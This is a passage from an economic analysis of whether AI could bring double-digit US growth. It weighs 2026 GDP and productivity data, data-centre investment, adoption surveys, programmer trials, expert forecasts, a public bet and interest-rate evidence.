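Trade barriers do much less harm unless they cut off essential supplies. CBO (2026) lists higher tariffs among the things slowing American growth in 2026, but still expects growth to rise that year. A tariff on chips makes each AI worker more expensive, but falling prices would soon cancel the increase. Export controls that keep advanced chips or chip-making machines out of a country are harder to overcome, and they slow growth there more than in the countries that impose them.

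Past cyberattacks have been far too small to stop explosive growth, though Moll and Imas list cyberattacks among the things that could. American officials put the damage from NotPetya, a 2017 attack that crippled shipping and drug companies, at about $10 billion, or roughly 0.01 percent of that year's world output. To take one percentage point a year off American growth for a decade, attacks would have to destroy about $300 billion of output in the first year, with the annual loss growing by $300 billion each year to about $3 trillion in the tenth.

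AI could make attacks that large possible by finding software weaknesses faster than people can fix them, though defenders can use the same tools. Fear might do more harm than the attacks, because a bank or power company that expects constant break-ins will hesitate to let AI agents run its systems. That would slow adoption even if no attacks occurred.

### Regulation, opposition and rivalry between states

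The economist Bryan Caplan thinks politics will limit growth more than anything else. In *Explosive Growth Bet* (2023), he asks how world output could soar when people wait a decade for building permits. He expects many small rules to obstruct growth slowly, as they did nuclear power, rather than an outright ban. He thinks a super-persuasive AI wouldn't help, because there is a limit to how persuasive anyone can be.

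Caplan describes explosive growth as output more than doubling in a year, but his bet with the writer Matthew Barnett sets the threshold at 30 percent. The formula for build times supports his argument at that threshold, since growth of 31 percent would fall to 9 percent if every project took ten years. But his argument is weaker against growth of 10 percent. Also, not every project needs a permit, and firms can put new software or a new robot into an existing building at once. They can apply for permits long before they need them, as long as they know roughly what they will want to build.

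Barnett thinks physical bottlenecks will eventually stop growth from speeding up, but perhaps only at a rate that seems extremely high today. The Foundation for American Innovation thinks institutions would fail well before that. It accepts that China grew by 10 percent a year, but likens this to a car going from 0 to 60 miles an hour in four seconds, which passengers can survive, and explosive growth to going from 60 to 600 in the same time, which would kill them. It argues that explosive growth would require governments to override property rights on a massive scale, which would amount to a change of regime.

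The comparison is a good reason to doubt 30 percent growth. It is a weaker reason to doubt 10 percent, since the step from 2 to 10 percent is no larger than the one China took. But China's growth also involved demolishing whole neighbourhoods over residents' objections, which voters in rich democracies can block. They have more reason to do so if they expect to lose their jobs, and residents in many American counties have already blocked data centres.

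A reader replied to Caplan that countries whose regulators give way could outcompete those whose regulators hold out. This may be the best answer to his argument, because double-digit growth requires only one frontier country to allow it. If one did, others would see its wealth and military power growing several times as fast as their own. Governments that feel threatened can move quickly. The United States built the first atomic bombs in about three years, and in 2020 it paid companies to manufacture Covid vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked.

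Rivalry could also raise investment. In the automated economy with capital worth 1.7 years of output, saving 40 percent of output instead of 25 would raise growth from about 10 to 19 percent a year. However, a frightened government would spend some of the extra saving on weapons, which count in GDP when the army buys them but don't help to build more machines. If weapons took two thirds of the extra saving, growth would be about 13 percent. Rivalry also makes export controls and war more likely, and data centres and power stations concentrated in a few places would be obvious targets.

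## What economic data show so far

AI can add to GDP through investment, when companies build data centres and fill them with chips, and through use, when it helps people produce more per hour of work. Double-digit growth would require a very large effect from use, but so far the effect of investment is much easier to find in the statistics.

### Growth and productivity in 2026

U.S. economic growth is strong but well within the normal range. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), from the government agency that measures GDP, reports that real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter, up from 2.2 percent in the second. An annual rate shows how much GDP would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a year, so output rose by about 1.1 percent in the three months. The average annual rate since 1947 is 3.1 percent, according to Econbrowser's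 *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026).

A single strong quarter is weak evidence of a trend. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) shows quarterly growth rates swinging between 0.1 percent and more than 4 percent since the start of 2025. The first official estimate for the third quarter was 3.4 percent, almost a point below the 4.3 percent in the title.

Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, is more likely to show the effects of using AI. The figures below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) revised third-quarter release, *Productivity and Costs* (2026), and cover all business except farming.

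| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| 1947 to 2026 | 2.2% |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
| Third quarter of 2026 alone, as an annual rate | 4.9% |

Productivity growth has recovered from the weak 2010s to about its post-war average. The most encouraging figure for optimists is the 5.0 percent rise in output per hour at non-financial corporations over the year. Manufacturing productivity fell 0.1 percent over the same period, which is roughly what one would expect if AI helps with office work but hardly at all with factory work.

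These productivity numbers are also imprecise compared with the effects people hope to find in them. In November, BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reported a yearly gain of 2.1 percent, which the bureau later revised to 2.4 percent. That 0.3-point revision is as large as many estimates of AI's total effect on productivity so far.

### The money going into data centres

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle do most of the building. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, June 2026) adds up their capital spending from company filings and forecasts. *The macro implications of the AI investment boom* (Slok, van Steenis and colleagues, October 2026) gives later estimates.

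| Year | Capital spending by the five firms (June) | Later estimate (October) | Share of US GDP (June) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | – | 0.6% |
| 2024 | $226 billion | – | 0.8% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | – | 1.2% |
| 2026 | $755 billion (forecast) | $892 billion | 2.4% |
| 2027 | $1,090 billion (estimate) | $1,131 billion | 3.4% |

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how much these firms would spend. In September 2025 they expected $465 billion in 2026, about half the latest figure. The totals include spending on warehouses and other things unrelated to AI, and on data centres in other countries, so the shares of American GDP are only approximate.

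The AI investment boom is very large by historical standards. *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok, 2026) puts the peak of the telecoms boom at 1.2 percent of GDP in 2000, shortly before it collapsed, and the peak of the housing boom at 6.6 percent in 2005. Railway spending averaged 2.3 percent of GDP a year between 1865 and 1890, according to Slok and colleagues.

Only an increase in spending adds to growth, however. If the five firms spend $892 billion this year, the increase from last year will be $511 billion, or about 1.6 percent of GDP. Forecasters expect their spending to stay at roughly 3 percent of GDP from 2027 to 2029. Building data centres would then add very little to the growth rate, because spending would rise only slightly each year.

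### Why imported chips have to come off

GDP covers what a country produces, while investment covers what its firms buy, wherever it was made. Statisticians therefore calculate

GDP = household consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data centre in Texas, of which $6 billion goes on servers from Asia and $4 billion on American builders, cables and cooling equipment. Investment rises by $10 billion and imports rise by $6 billion, so American GDP rises by $4 billion. Statisticians subtract the imports because the investment figure includes servers made abroad, not because importing them makes the country poorer. The $6 billion counts towards the GDP of the places that made the servers, so world GDP includes the full $10 billion.

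In the third quarter, consumer spending and private investment together grew at an annual rate of 5.8 percent, according to BEA, but part of that demand went to foreign suppliers. Rainey (2026), citing the first estimate, reports in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* that investment in computers and related equipment rose at a rate of 37.4 percent and that imports of chips and similar goods also surged.

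The share that companies import is uncertain. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), by four economists on the Federal Reserve's staff, is the most thorough review of AI's economic effects so far. It estimates that about half of data-centre spending goes on imports, according to a summary by the Chinese financial site JRJ. On that basis, this year's extra $511 billion of spending would directly add at most about 0.8 percentage points to American growth, and less if some of it only pays for higher prices or for buildings abroad.

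### How much of recent growth came from building AI

In November, the investment firm Apollo estimated in *AI Spending Powers 65% of GDP Growth* that AI investment contributed about 1.3 of the roughly 2 percentage points by which the economy grew over three quarters. This is one of the highest estimates of AI's contribution, and others are far lower.

| Estimate | Period | Contribution of building AI |
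|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Last three quarters | 1.3 of about 2 points (65%) |
| Wachter and Wachter | Year to the end of 2025 | About a fifth of 2.2% growth |
| Pantheon Macroeconomics | First three quarters of 2025 | 0.3 of 2.5 points (12%) |
| Furman | The whole boom so far | GDP 0.3% higher, or 0.6% with stock market gains |

Fortune (2026) reports the estimate from Pantheon, a forecasting firm. Pantheon's and Apollo's estimates differ partly because of their dates, since spending has roughly doubled since 2025. Imports probably explain much of the rest of the gap. If Apollo's 1.3 points measures spending before subtracting imports, and half of that spending went abroad, the contribution falls to about 0.65 points, or a third of growth. Software would make the true share somewhat higher, because much of the software American firms buy is written by American firms.

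Even that share doesn't mean growth would have been a third lower without AI. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, who was President Obama's chief economist, tried to estimate the difference AI made. He used the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy to compare the actual economy with a simulated one that had no data-centre boom. He estimated that the boom itself had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent. The rise in share prices that came with it, which makes shareholders spend more, doubled the effect to 0.6 percent. Together, they lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

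Furman's number is small partly because he thinks most of the equipment comes from abroad, and partly because the economy was already close to full employment, so extra demand pushes up interest rates and displaces other spending. House-building fell at an annual rate of 3.3 percent in the third quarter, and the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) similarly describes weaker housing investment as offsetting the pressure from data centres. Furman warns that this is one model and not the definitive truth, but his estimate is more useful for judging AI's net effect on growth. Apollo's figure is better read as a description of where new spending is going.

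On either reading, building at the present scale can't bring double-digit growth. With half the equipment imported, AI spending would have to rise by 16 percent of GDP, or about $5 trillion, to add 8 percentage points to growth in a single year. That increase is more than five times what the five firms will spend in 2026, and spending would have to rise by at least as much again the next year.

### What the boom has done to prices

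Carollo and colleagues found that the boom has already raised inflation. Memory chips, storage devices and circuit boards have become more expensive because data centres need so many of them. JRJ reports that consumer prices for a group of goods that includes computers, televisions and software rose nearly 8 percent in the year to March 2026, after falling about 3 percent a year for the previous three years. Software firms may also be charging customers for new AI features.

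The effect is a noticeable but limited rise in overall inflation, whereas a productive new technology is usually expected to make things cheaper. Carollo and colleagues expect that AI could eventually lower firms' costs and prices, but they can't see this in the data yet.

Shortages could also slow construction. Companies announced plans for more than $1 trillion of new data centres in 2025, compared with almost $300 billion in 2024. Some companies now face a wait of over five years for certain gas turbines, up from two.

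### How many people use AI, and how much

Estimates of AI adoption in the United States vary widely depending on whether they count firms or workers. The Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a Census Bureau estimate that about 18 percent of firms used AI at the end of 2025. According to TechInformed's summary of the note, about 41 percent of workers used generative AI for work in November 2025, and 78 percent of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI.

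All three figures can be true. If a country has one large firm that uses AI and nine tiny ones that don't, its adoption rate is 10 percent by firm and perhaps 90 percent by worker. The surveys also ask different people. A manager may not know that half the staff use a chatbot, and a firm may count itself as an adopter after buying a few licences.

AI use among workers is still spreading, though not explosively. *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026) reports that 37 percent of workers used it in August 2025, three months before the 41 percent figure. The number of heavy users matters more for growth, and Carollo and colleagues cite surveys in which only about 10 percent of workers use AI every day. Firms mostly confine it to a few functions such as IT, marketing and personnel. Comparatively few use it in research and development, where it would have to work for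 AI-driven research to produce fast growth.

### Why productivity growth probably picked up for other reasons

Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI has had a small effect on overall productivity so far. Productivity has grown 0.8 percentage points a year faster since late 2019 than in the previous business cycle, but they conclude that this pickup "likely reflects factors that predated" the spread of generative AI.

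Timing is the main reason. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, three years into the current cycle, and in autumn 2023 only about 4 percent of firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI. Economists have suggested several earlier causes, including a surge of new businesses during the pandemic, workers moving to better-matched jobs, remote work, and labour shortages that pushed firms to automate with older technology.

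A rough calculation supports this. In a large Danish study, workers who used chatbots in 2023 and 2024 reported saving about 3 percent of their working time. If 41 percent of American workers saved that much and turned all of it into extra output, productivity would be 1.2 percent higher. Over the four years since ChatGPT appeared, that is 0.3 percentage points a year, well below 0.8. Newer models must save some people far more time, so the figure for 2026 alone could be higher.

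Cakir Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, date the rise in productivity above its old trend to late 2022, which is more consistent with the optimists' view. They found that productivity grew faster in industries with higher AI adoption, but that adoption explained little of the overall change. A small set of industries produced most of the gains.

### The best case that AI already matters

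Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist who has studied computers and productivity since the 1990s, thinks a productivity take-off has begun. In the *Financial Times* in February 2026, he estimated that American productivity had grown by about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly twice the average of the previous decade. The government had just revised job growth down by about 400,000 while output stayed strong, so firms were using fewer workers to produce that output than earlier figures had suggested.

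The estimate relied on growth of 3.7 percent in the last quarter of 2025. The official figure for that quarter is now 0.2 percent, partly because of a government shutdown. But in the third quarter of 2026, output rose at an annual rate of 4.9 percent while hours worked did not rise, which fits the pattern Brynjolfsson described more clearly than the 2025 data did. Lower immigration has almost stopped the labour force from growing, so flat hours are weaker evidence for AI than they seem, but the fast growth in output per hour still needs an explanation.

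Brynjolfsson also argues that official figures should understate a new technology's benefits at first. Suppose ten of a firm's 100 workers spend a year redesigning its work around AI. Sales fall by 10 percent while hours stay the same, so measured productivity falls by 10 percent, even though the firm has built something valuable that official figures leave out. Productivity rises later, when the redesign pays off, and the dip and recovery trace a J-shaped curve. Torsten Slok, Apollo's chief economist, is agnostic. He wrote that there may be such a J-curve for AI, then added "Maybe not" (quoted in Ma 2026). The J-curve explanation is hard to refute early on because it predicts weak data at first.

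The strongest direct evidence comes from the sector that uses AI most. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) shows that productivity in software, media and telecoms has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, and much faster than in the rest of the economy. The effect looks real, but the sector produces only about one twentieth of GDP. Even if its productivity grew 5 percentage points a year faster, national productivity growth would rise by less than 0.3 percentage points.

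Furman thinks AI is starting to raise productivity a little, and that the signs are visible "if you squint". The national data show little more than that. Wider gains would have to appear in the accounts of companies outside tech, where Apollo's *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector* finds no financial return.

### Trials with programmers

Unlike national statistics, randomised trials can show what would have happened without AI, because access to it is assigned at random. Most of the good trials have studied programmers.

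The largest trial covered 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, some of whom received an AI coding assistant. Those with the assistant completed 26 percent more tasks, with a wide margin of error, and less experienced developers gained most. In 2025 METR got the opposite result in a smaller trial. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in large open-source projects they knew well, and for each task METR decided at random whether they could use AI. Tasks with AI took them 19 percent longer. Afterwards the developers still believed AI had made them 20 percent faster, so surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them may be unreliable.

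METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported the results in February 2026. Developers from the original trial now took about 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits 4 percent less, though neither result clearly differed from zero. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, a problem that grows as AI improves. Some refused to take part, and others held back the tasks for which AI would have helped most.

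METR's later experiment avoided part of this problem because everyone in it had some AI. People with Claude Fable 5 made progress 1.8 times as fast as people with a model from earlier in the year. Together, the trials suggest that AI helped experienced programmers little or not at all in early 2025 but a lot by late 2026, at least on tasks with a clear goal. Firms' finished output has risen less than their programmers' output, as Chen and Stratton found when code reviews became a bottleneck. Software is only about 2 percent of GDP, so making everyone who writes it 26 percent more productive would directly produce a one-time increase in GDP of about half a percent.

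### What executives report

*Firm Data on AI*, by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues, is the broadest survey of firms. Between November 2025 and January 2026, central banks and a university put the same questions to nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* reports that 69 percent of the businesses used AI. Yet over 80 percent saw no effect on productivity in the previous three years. According to TBPN Digest (2026), the executives themselves used AI for an average of only an hour and a half a week, and they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years.

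That forecast amounts to less than half a percentage point a year. Executives know their own firms' budgets and plans, so their forecast is decent evidence about the near future if AI stays roughly as it is. But they have no special knowledge of what next year's models will be able to do.

American executives were more positive a few months later, according to *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026). They reported productivity gains and expected more, especially in finance and high-skill services. The gains they perceived were larger than those in their firms' measured results. Some of this gap may be the same overconfidence that METR found in programmers. But the executives also said that AI mostly helped them develop new products and win customers rather than cut costs, and those benefits take longer to appear in the accounts.

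### The dispute over young workers

If AI were replacing people, employment should fall first in the jobs it does best. Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen looked for this in monthly records of millions of workers from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They compared people aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, with older colleagues and with people in less exposed work. After generative AI spread, employment of the young workers in exposed occupations fell by 13 percent relative to the others. In a later version of the study, cited by Carollo and colleagues, the fall is 16 percent.

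The comparison removes the effects of anything that hit a whole firm equally, such as a bad year for sales. It is less good at removing causes that hit junior programmers in particular. Two events may have done so: technology companies hired far too many people during the pandemic, and interest rates rose sharply in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared.

Danish data could help separate these explanations, because Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard were able to link official records of jobs and pay to surveys showing which workplaces had adopted chatbots. They found a similar decline among young Danes in exposed occupations, but the Forecasting Research Institute notes that it was not strongly linked to whether a worker's own employer had adopted AI. If chatbots were doing junior workers' jobs, the decline should have been largest at the employers that used them. In an earlier study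 of 25,000 Danish workers, the two economists found no effect of chatbots on pay or hours, and ruled out average effects of more than about 2 percent.

Their result weakens the case that AI caused the decline but doesn't rule it out. A firm may stop hiring juniors before it adopts AI because it expects to need fewer of them, and employees may use chatbots without their employer's knowledge. Denmark is also a small country with its own labour rules, so the result may not apply elsewhere. Carollo and colleagues see some effect on early-career workers, mostly through less hiring rather than layoffs, and think most of the change is still to come.

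Either way, the effect on the whole economy is small. If young people in highly exposed jobs make up 2 percent of all workers, a 16 percent drop in their number is a loss of about 0.3 percent of total employment, and many will have found other jobs. Pay in the exposed occupations hasn't fallen.

### What a small effect so far can rule out

The data show that today's AI, as firms now use it, is not producing anything close to double-digit growth. Simulations that predicted a surge in growth by now were wrong about the timing. The data also count against the idea that growth follows advances in AI capability within about a year. Models can finish a week's worth of programming and prove famous theorems, but nine in ten workers don't use AI every day.

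The economic data so far are much less informative about the 2030s. AI could have added the same 0.1 percentage points to growth in two countries in 2025, even if its contribution then rises by another 0.1 points each year in the first and doubles each year in the second.

| Year | Slow path: points added to growth | Fast path: points added to growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2026 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
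| 2027 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 2028 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 2029 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 2030 | 0.6 | 3.2 |
| 2031 | 0.7 | 6.4 |
| 2032 | 0.8 | 12.8 |

The two countries are identical in 2026. In 2028 they differ by 0.4 points, which an economist could easily miss, since productivity growth often changes by a full point from one year to the next for no obvious reason. The difference would not be plain until 2029 or 2030, when the second country would be two or three years from double-digit growth. But anyone who forecasts fast growth could use the same table to excuse the forecast for several more years, and nothing in the current data shows that AI's contribution is doubling.

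Other statistics should show AI's effects sooner than GDP. One is the labour share, the portion of output that goes to workers, which has to fall if machines replace workers on a large scale. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, it was 52.7 percent in the business sector in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. But it was above 60 percent in 2000 and had fallen a long way before chatbots were widely used, and a single quarter of very high profits can move it. A fall of several points within two years, largest in the industries that use AI most, would be much harder to explain without AI.

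## What experts, bettors and financial markets expect

Economic data so far fit both a slow and a fast path through the 2030s, so anyone judging the fast path has to rely partly on forecasts. People make forecasts explicitly in surveys and implicitly when they place bets, buy bonds or build data centres. Unlike survey respondents, bettors and investors can lose money if they are wrong.

The most detailed survey comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran it from October 2025 to February 2026. It covered 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 401 members of the public and 38 "superforecasters", people who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests. Respondents spent eight hours on average answering it. They predicted average US growth for 2025–2029 and for 2045–2049, first taking everything into account and then assuming each of three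 scenarios for what AI could do by the end of 2030. The table combines the company staff and policy researchers as "AI experts".

| Scenario | What AI can do by the end of 2030 | Economists' probability | AI experts' probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of freelance programming jobs that take a person a day; unloads dishwashers in some homes | 39% | 38% |
| Moderate | Nearly all freelance programming jobs of up to five days; does the dishes in any American home as fast as most people | 47% | 46% |
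| Rapid | Outperforms every freelance programmer; cuts years of research to months or days; does the dishes in any home and fixes the plumbing | 14% | 16% |

An ability counts only if the AI is as reliable as a professional and costs no more. The rapid scenario therefore comes close to what Hendrycks and colleagues call Replacement AI, though it does not specify whether firms use the technology. Most of 2026's advances came after the survey closed. Models have already passed the slow scenario's threshold for programming, at least on METR's tasks.

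### Modest growth even from very capable AI

No group's median growth forecast was close to double digits, even assuming rapid AI progress. The table gives the medians. For the last column, respondents gave the rate they thought growth had a 10 percent chance of exceeding.

| Group | 2025–2029 | 2025–2029, rapid AI | 2045–2049 | 2045–2049, rapid AI | 10% chance of more than this, 2045–2049, rapid AI |
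|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 7.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 7.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 7.1% |

Even 2.5 percent is fairly optimistic, since eight of nine forecasts for 2025–2029 by government agencies, banks and other institutions were between 1.9 and 2.1 percent. But 3.5 percent is strikingly low for an economy in which machines have been able to do almost any job for 15 years. The United States grew faster, by about 4 percent a year, from 1951 to 1973.

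The researchers also combined each group's individual forecasts into a single range of outcomes. The economists' combined forecast gives about a 1 percent chance that growth averages more than 10 percent in 2045–2049, rising to 5 percent if AI progress is rapid. For AI experts, the chance is 1.4 percent, rising to 10.4 percent with rapid progress. About a quarter of the AI experts were far more optimistic, giving a central forecast of at least 10 percent growth in the rapid scenario.

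The survey's dates make it less informative about the next 10 to 15 years than it seems. The first period ends a year before the date the scenarios describe, so most of its growth would come before the most capable machines existed. Neither period covers 2030 to 2044, when a boom would be most likely if the optimists are right, so a respondent could expect growth of 12 percent in 2036 and still answer 3 percent for both periods. Some respondents thought AI's gains would be largely over by 2045. One economist explained that if the main burst of adoption came between 2040 and 2045, growth in the following five years would be much lower.

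The respondents' written reasons suggest that few of the economists had such a boom in mind. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, many expected AI to spread slowly and unevenly, as electricity, cars and personal computers did. Others pointed to the time it takes to build power stations and data centres, and several doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth because none ever has. One economist thought that many uses of AI would never show up in GDP.

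The most optimistic respondents mostly expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh these obstacles. One thought natural resources, politics and how much people can consume would limit sustainable growth to around 20 percent. Another, an economist, entered 20 percent for the best case and minus 100 percent for the worst, to allow for a catastrophe. The economist said such numbers become "somewhat meaningless".

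### Who answered the survey

The institute invited 4,866 experts and got 121 usable responses, or about one in forty. The economists who took part were younger than those invited, had published less in leading journals and were more likely to work in Europe. Only two were among those the researchers classed as well known. Giving more weight to the under-represented kinds of economist lowered the rapid-scenario forecast for 2045–2049 from 4.0 to 3.5 percent. This suggests that more experienced and North American economists are more cautious.

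Economists have spent their careers studying economies that grow at a steady 2 or 3 percent. This experience protects them from getting carried away by each new technology, but it would also make them slow to recognise a real break with the past. The survey also showed a chart of past growth next to the box for the forecast, and the researchers accept that this may have kept respondents' forecasts too close to past rates.

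People at AI companies know the technology best, but many of them chose the job because they expected great things of AI, and their employers benefit when investors expect the same. Given these incentives, the AI experts' median forecast of 5.3 percent growth is surprisingly low, although about half of that group work on policy. Predictions of 10 to 30 percent growth are a minority view even among people who work on AI. Superforecasters have less of a stake in the outcome, but they earned their reputation on fairly short-range questions about world politics, which is a poor test of how well they can predict growth in 2049.

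Economists may already have raised their expectations of AI. In February 2026, the institute surveyed a separate panel, in which the median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20 percent chance, compared with 10 percent in the main survey. (The 14 percent in the table is an average.) But the two panels' growth forecasts were much the same, so economists can come to expect more of AI without expecting much more growth from it.

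### Whether people disagree about AI or about the economy

Tom Cunningham has collected forecasts of AI's effect on growth that range from 0.07 to 30 extra percentage points a year. He thinks the disagreement is "about the AI, not about the economics", and the published forecasts support this view. Acemoglu's estimate, at the bottom of the range, is based on what the AI of 2023 could do to existing tasks, while the highest figures come from models in which machines can do everything. Acemoglu could accept those models' equations and still doubt that such machines will exist soon.

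The Forecasting Research Institute concluded the opposite, that economists disagree much more about what capable AI would do to the economy than about how capable it will be. It split the variation in economists' growth forecasts for 2025–2029 into three parts. About 84 percent was each economist's own uncertainty, 16 percent came from economists expecting different growth in the same AI scenario, and only 0.3 percent came from disagreement about which scenario would occur.

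This result is partly due to how little growth the economists expected AI to produce. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a chance of 6.7 percent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 percent or more. That 13.3-point gap in probability changes the overall growth forecast by only 0.13 percentage points if rapid progress adds one point to growth, but by 2.7 points if it adds 20. Among people who think AGI would transform the economy, the main disagreement would therefore be about whether AGI is coming, as Cunningham says.

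The scenarios also leave room for disagreement about AI, which the method counts as disagreement about economics. The researchers acknowledge that two people could both assume rapid progress but imagine different AI systems. The problem is larger for 2045–2049 because the scenarios stop in 2030. One superforecaster expected AGI well before 2050 in every scenario, while an economist expected AI's abilities to level off at some point. Their growth forecasts would differ within each scenario even if they agreed about how economies work.

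In the survey, many economists who assumed AI would be better than people at nearly everything still predicted growth of 3 or 4 percent, which Cunningham's explanation doesn't account for. Better evidence about when AGI will arrive therefore wouldn't settle their disagreement with the optimists.

### A bet at four to one

In August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill, the AI researcher Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen bet Ben Moll and Andrew Ho that American growth would reach 15 percent by the end of 2033. Under the terms of the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, MacAskill's side wins if real GDP per person in any quarter is at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Moll would then pay MacAskill $40,000 for a charity that works on problems such as AI safety, and Ho would pay Albanie and Cohen $100,000 each. Otherwise, MacAskill would pay Moll $10,000,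 and Albanie and Cohen would each pay Ho $25,000.

At these odds, a bettor who cares only about the average payoff should back fast growth if its probability p satisfies

4 × p > 1 − p

which means p must be above 20 percent. The bet therefore suggests that the optimists' probabilities are above 20 percent and the sceptics' below it, but not by how much. Moll would expect to gain $9,500 on average if he thought the chance was 1 percent, and $2,500 if he thought it was 15 percent. MacAskill would expect to gain at 25 percent and also at 90 percent.

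The 20 percent dividing line is itself uncertain, because a dollar may not be worth the same in both futures. If explosive growth made everyone rich, an extra dollar might matter only half as much, and the line would rise to 33 percent. If it wiped out wages instead, a dollar might matter twice as much to people who live on a salary, and the line would fall to 11 percent. The optimists also have to trust the losers to pay in a world that has changed enormously, since nobody has set the money aside. And a bettor who expects to lose can still value a public bet for the attention it draws to a cause.

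The bet's threshold is also high. The sceptics would win even if the economy grew 12 percent a year from 2030 to 2033, which would be the fastest sustained peacetime boom in American history. Anthropic's extreme scenario, with GDP growth of 15.4 percent in 2030, would only just meet the threshold once population growth is subtracted. So anyone who sees a 20 percent chance of the threshold being met should see a higher chance of double-digit growth.

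Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* sides with Moll but treats the bet as a sincere disagreement. That seems right, and it makes the gap between the bettors and the survey more striking. The optimists accepted odds that make sense only if 15 percent growth within about seven years is a serious possibility. The surveyed economists' combined forecasts give almost no chance that growth averages even 10 percent before 2030, and about a 1 percent chance that it does so in the late 2040s. But five bettors who negotiated terms on social media are not a market, and people with moderate views had no reason to join.

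### What interest rates can reveal

Bond markets involve far more money and people. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. If most people expected this, lenders would become scarce and real interest rates (rates after subtracting inflation) would rise. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish made this argument in 2023. They added that fear of extinction should also raise rates, since people have little reason to save for a future they don't expect to see. Long-term real rates were not especially high, so the three concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI soon.

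In a simple version of the theory, real interest rates rise one for one with expected growth. If investors were certain that growth would be 10 percent instead of 2 percent for one of the next three decades, the yearly rate on a 30-year bond would be about 2.5 percentage points higher. If they thought the boom had only a 20 percent chance of happening, the rate would be about 0.4 points higher.

In May 2026, 30-year US government bonds paid about 2.7 percent above inflation, up from below zero in 2021. Most of that rise came in 2022, when central banks were fighting inflation and few investors were thinking about AGI. So although the rise is large enough, in principle, to reflect confidence in a boom, there is good reason to doubt that investors are confident of double-digit growth. Bond yields can't show whether investors see a one in five chance of it, because the effect of that belief,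 0.4 percentage points, would be hard to distinguish from the effects of everything else that moves interest rates.

Interest rates also depend on government debt. Wachter and Wachter estimate that faster growth, by making the debt easier to repay, could lower the rate on American government bonds by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points. Companies' borrowing for data centres raises rates, whether or not the spending ever pays off. Workers who fear that AI will take their jobs may save more, even if they think the country as a whole will prosper, and that would tend to lower rates.

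Uncertainty weakens the signal further, because a bond that pays out whatever happens is valuable to people who don't know whether a boom will come. Wachter and Wachter model an economy dominated by AI, with a 4 percent chance each year of a boom that nearly doubles consumption. On average, these booms add about 3.7 percentage points a year to growth. The table shows how much they change the return on safe bonds and the extra return investors demand for holding shares.

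| How strongly people dislike risk | Rise in the safe real interest rate | Rise in the extra return on shares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (mildly) | 1.9 points | 1.7 points |
| 3 | 0.5 points | 3.1 points |
| 6 (strongly) | 0.1 points | 3.6 points |

In the middle row, investors correctly expect much faster growth, yet the safe interest rate rises by only half a percentage point. Most of the effect is on the extra return that shareholders expect, which nobody can observe directly.

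Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi avoided some of these difficulties in a 2025 paper by looking only at the days around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. If each release had made investors more hopeful about growth, long-term interest rates should have risen. They typically fell instead, and stayed lower for weeks. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that investors either lowered their growth expectations or came to see extreme outcomes, good or bad, as less likely. The study covers a limited number of releases, and other news moved bond prices in the same weeks. The result still counts against the view that investors have steadily come to expect AGI, though it doesn't cover the much larger advances of 2026.

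### What company investment implies

The companies building data centres have made the largest bet on AI. Wachter and Wachter estimate how much more productive these companies' executives must think AI has become to justify their spending. Their estimate is the source of a widely quoted range of 5 to 58 percentage points of extra GDP growth by 2030.

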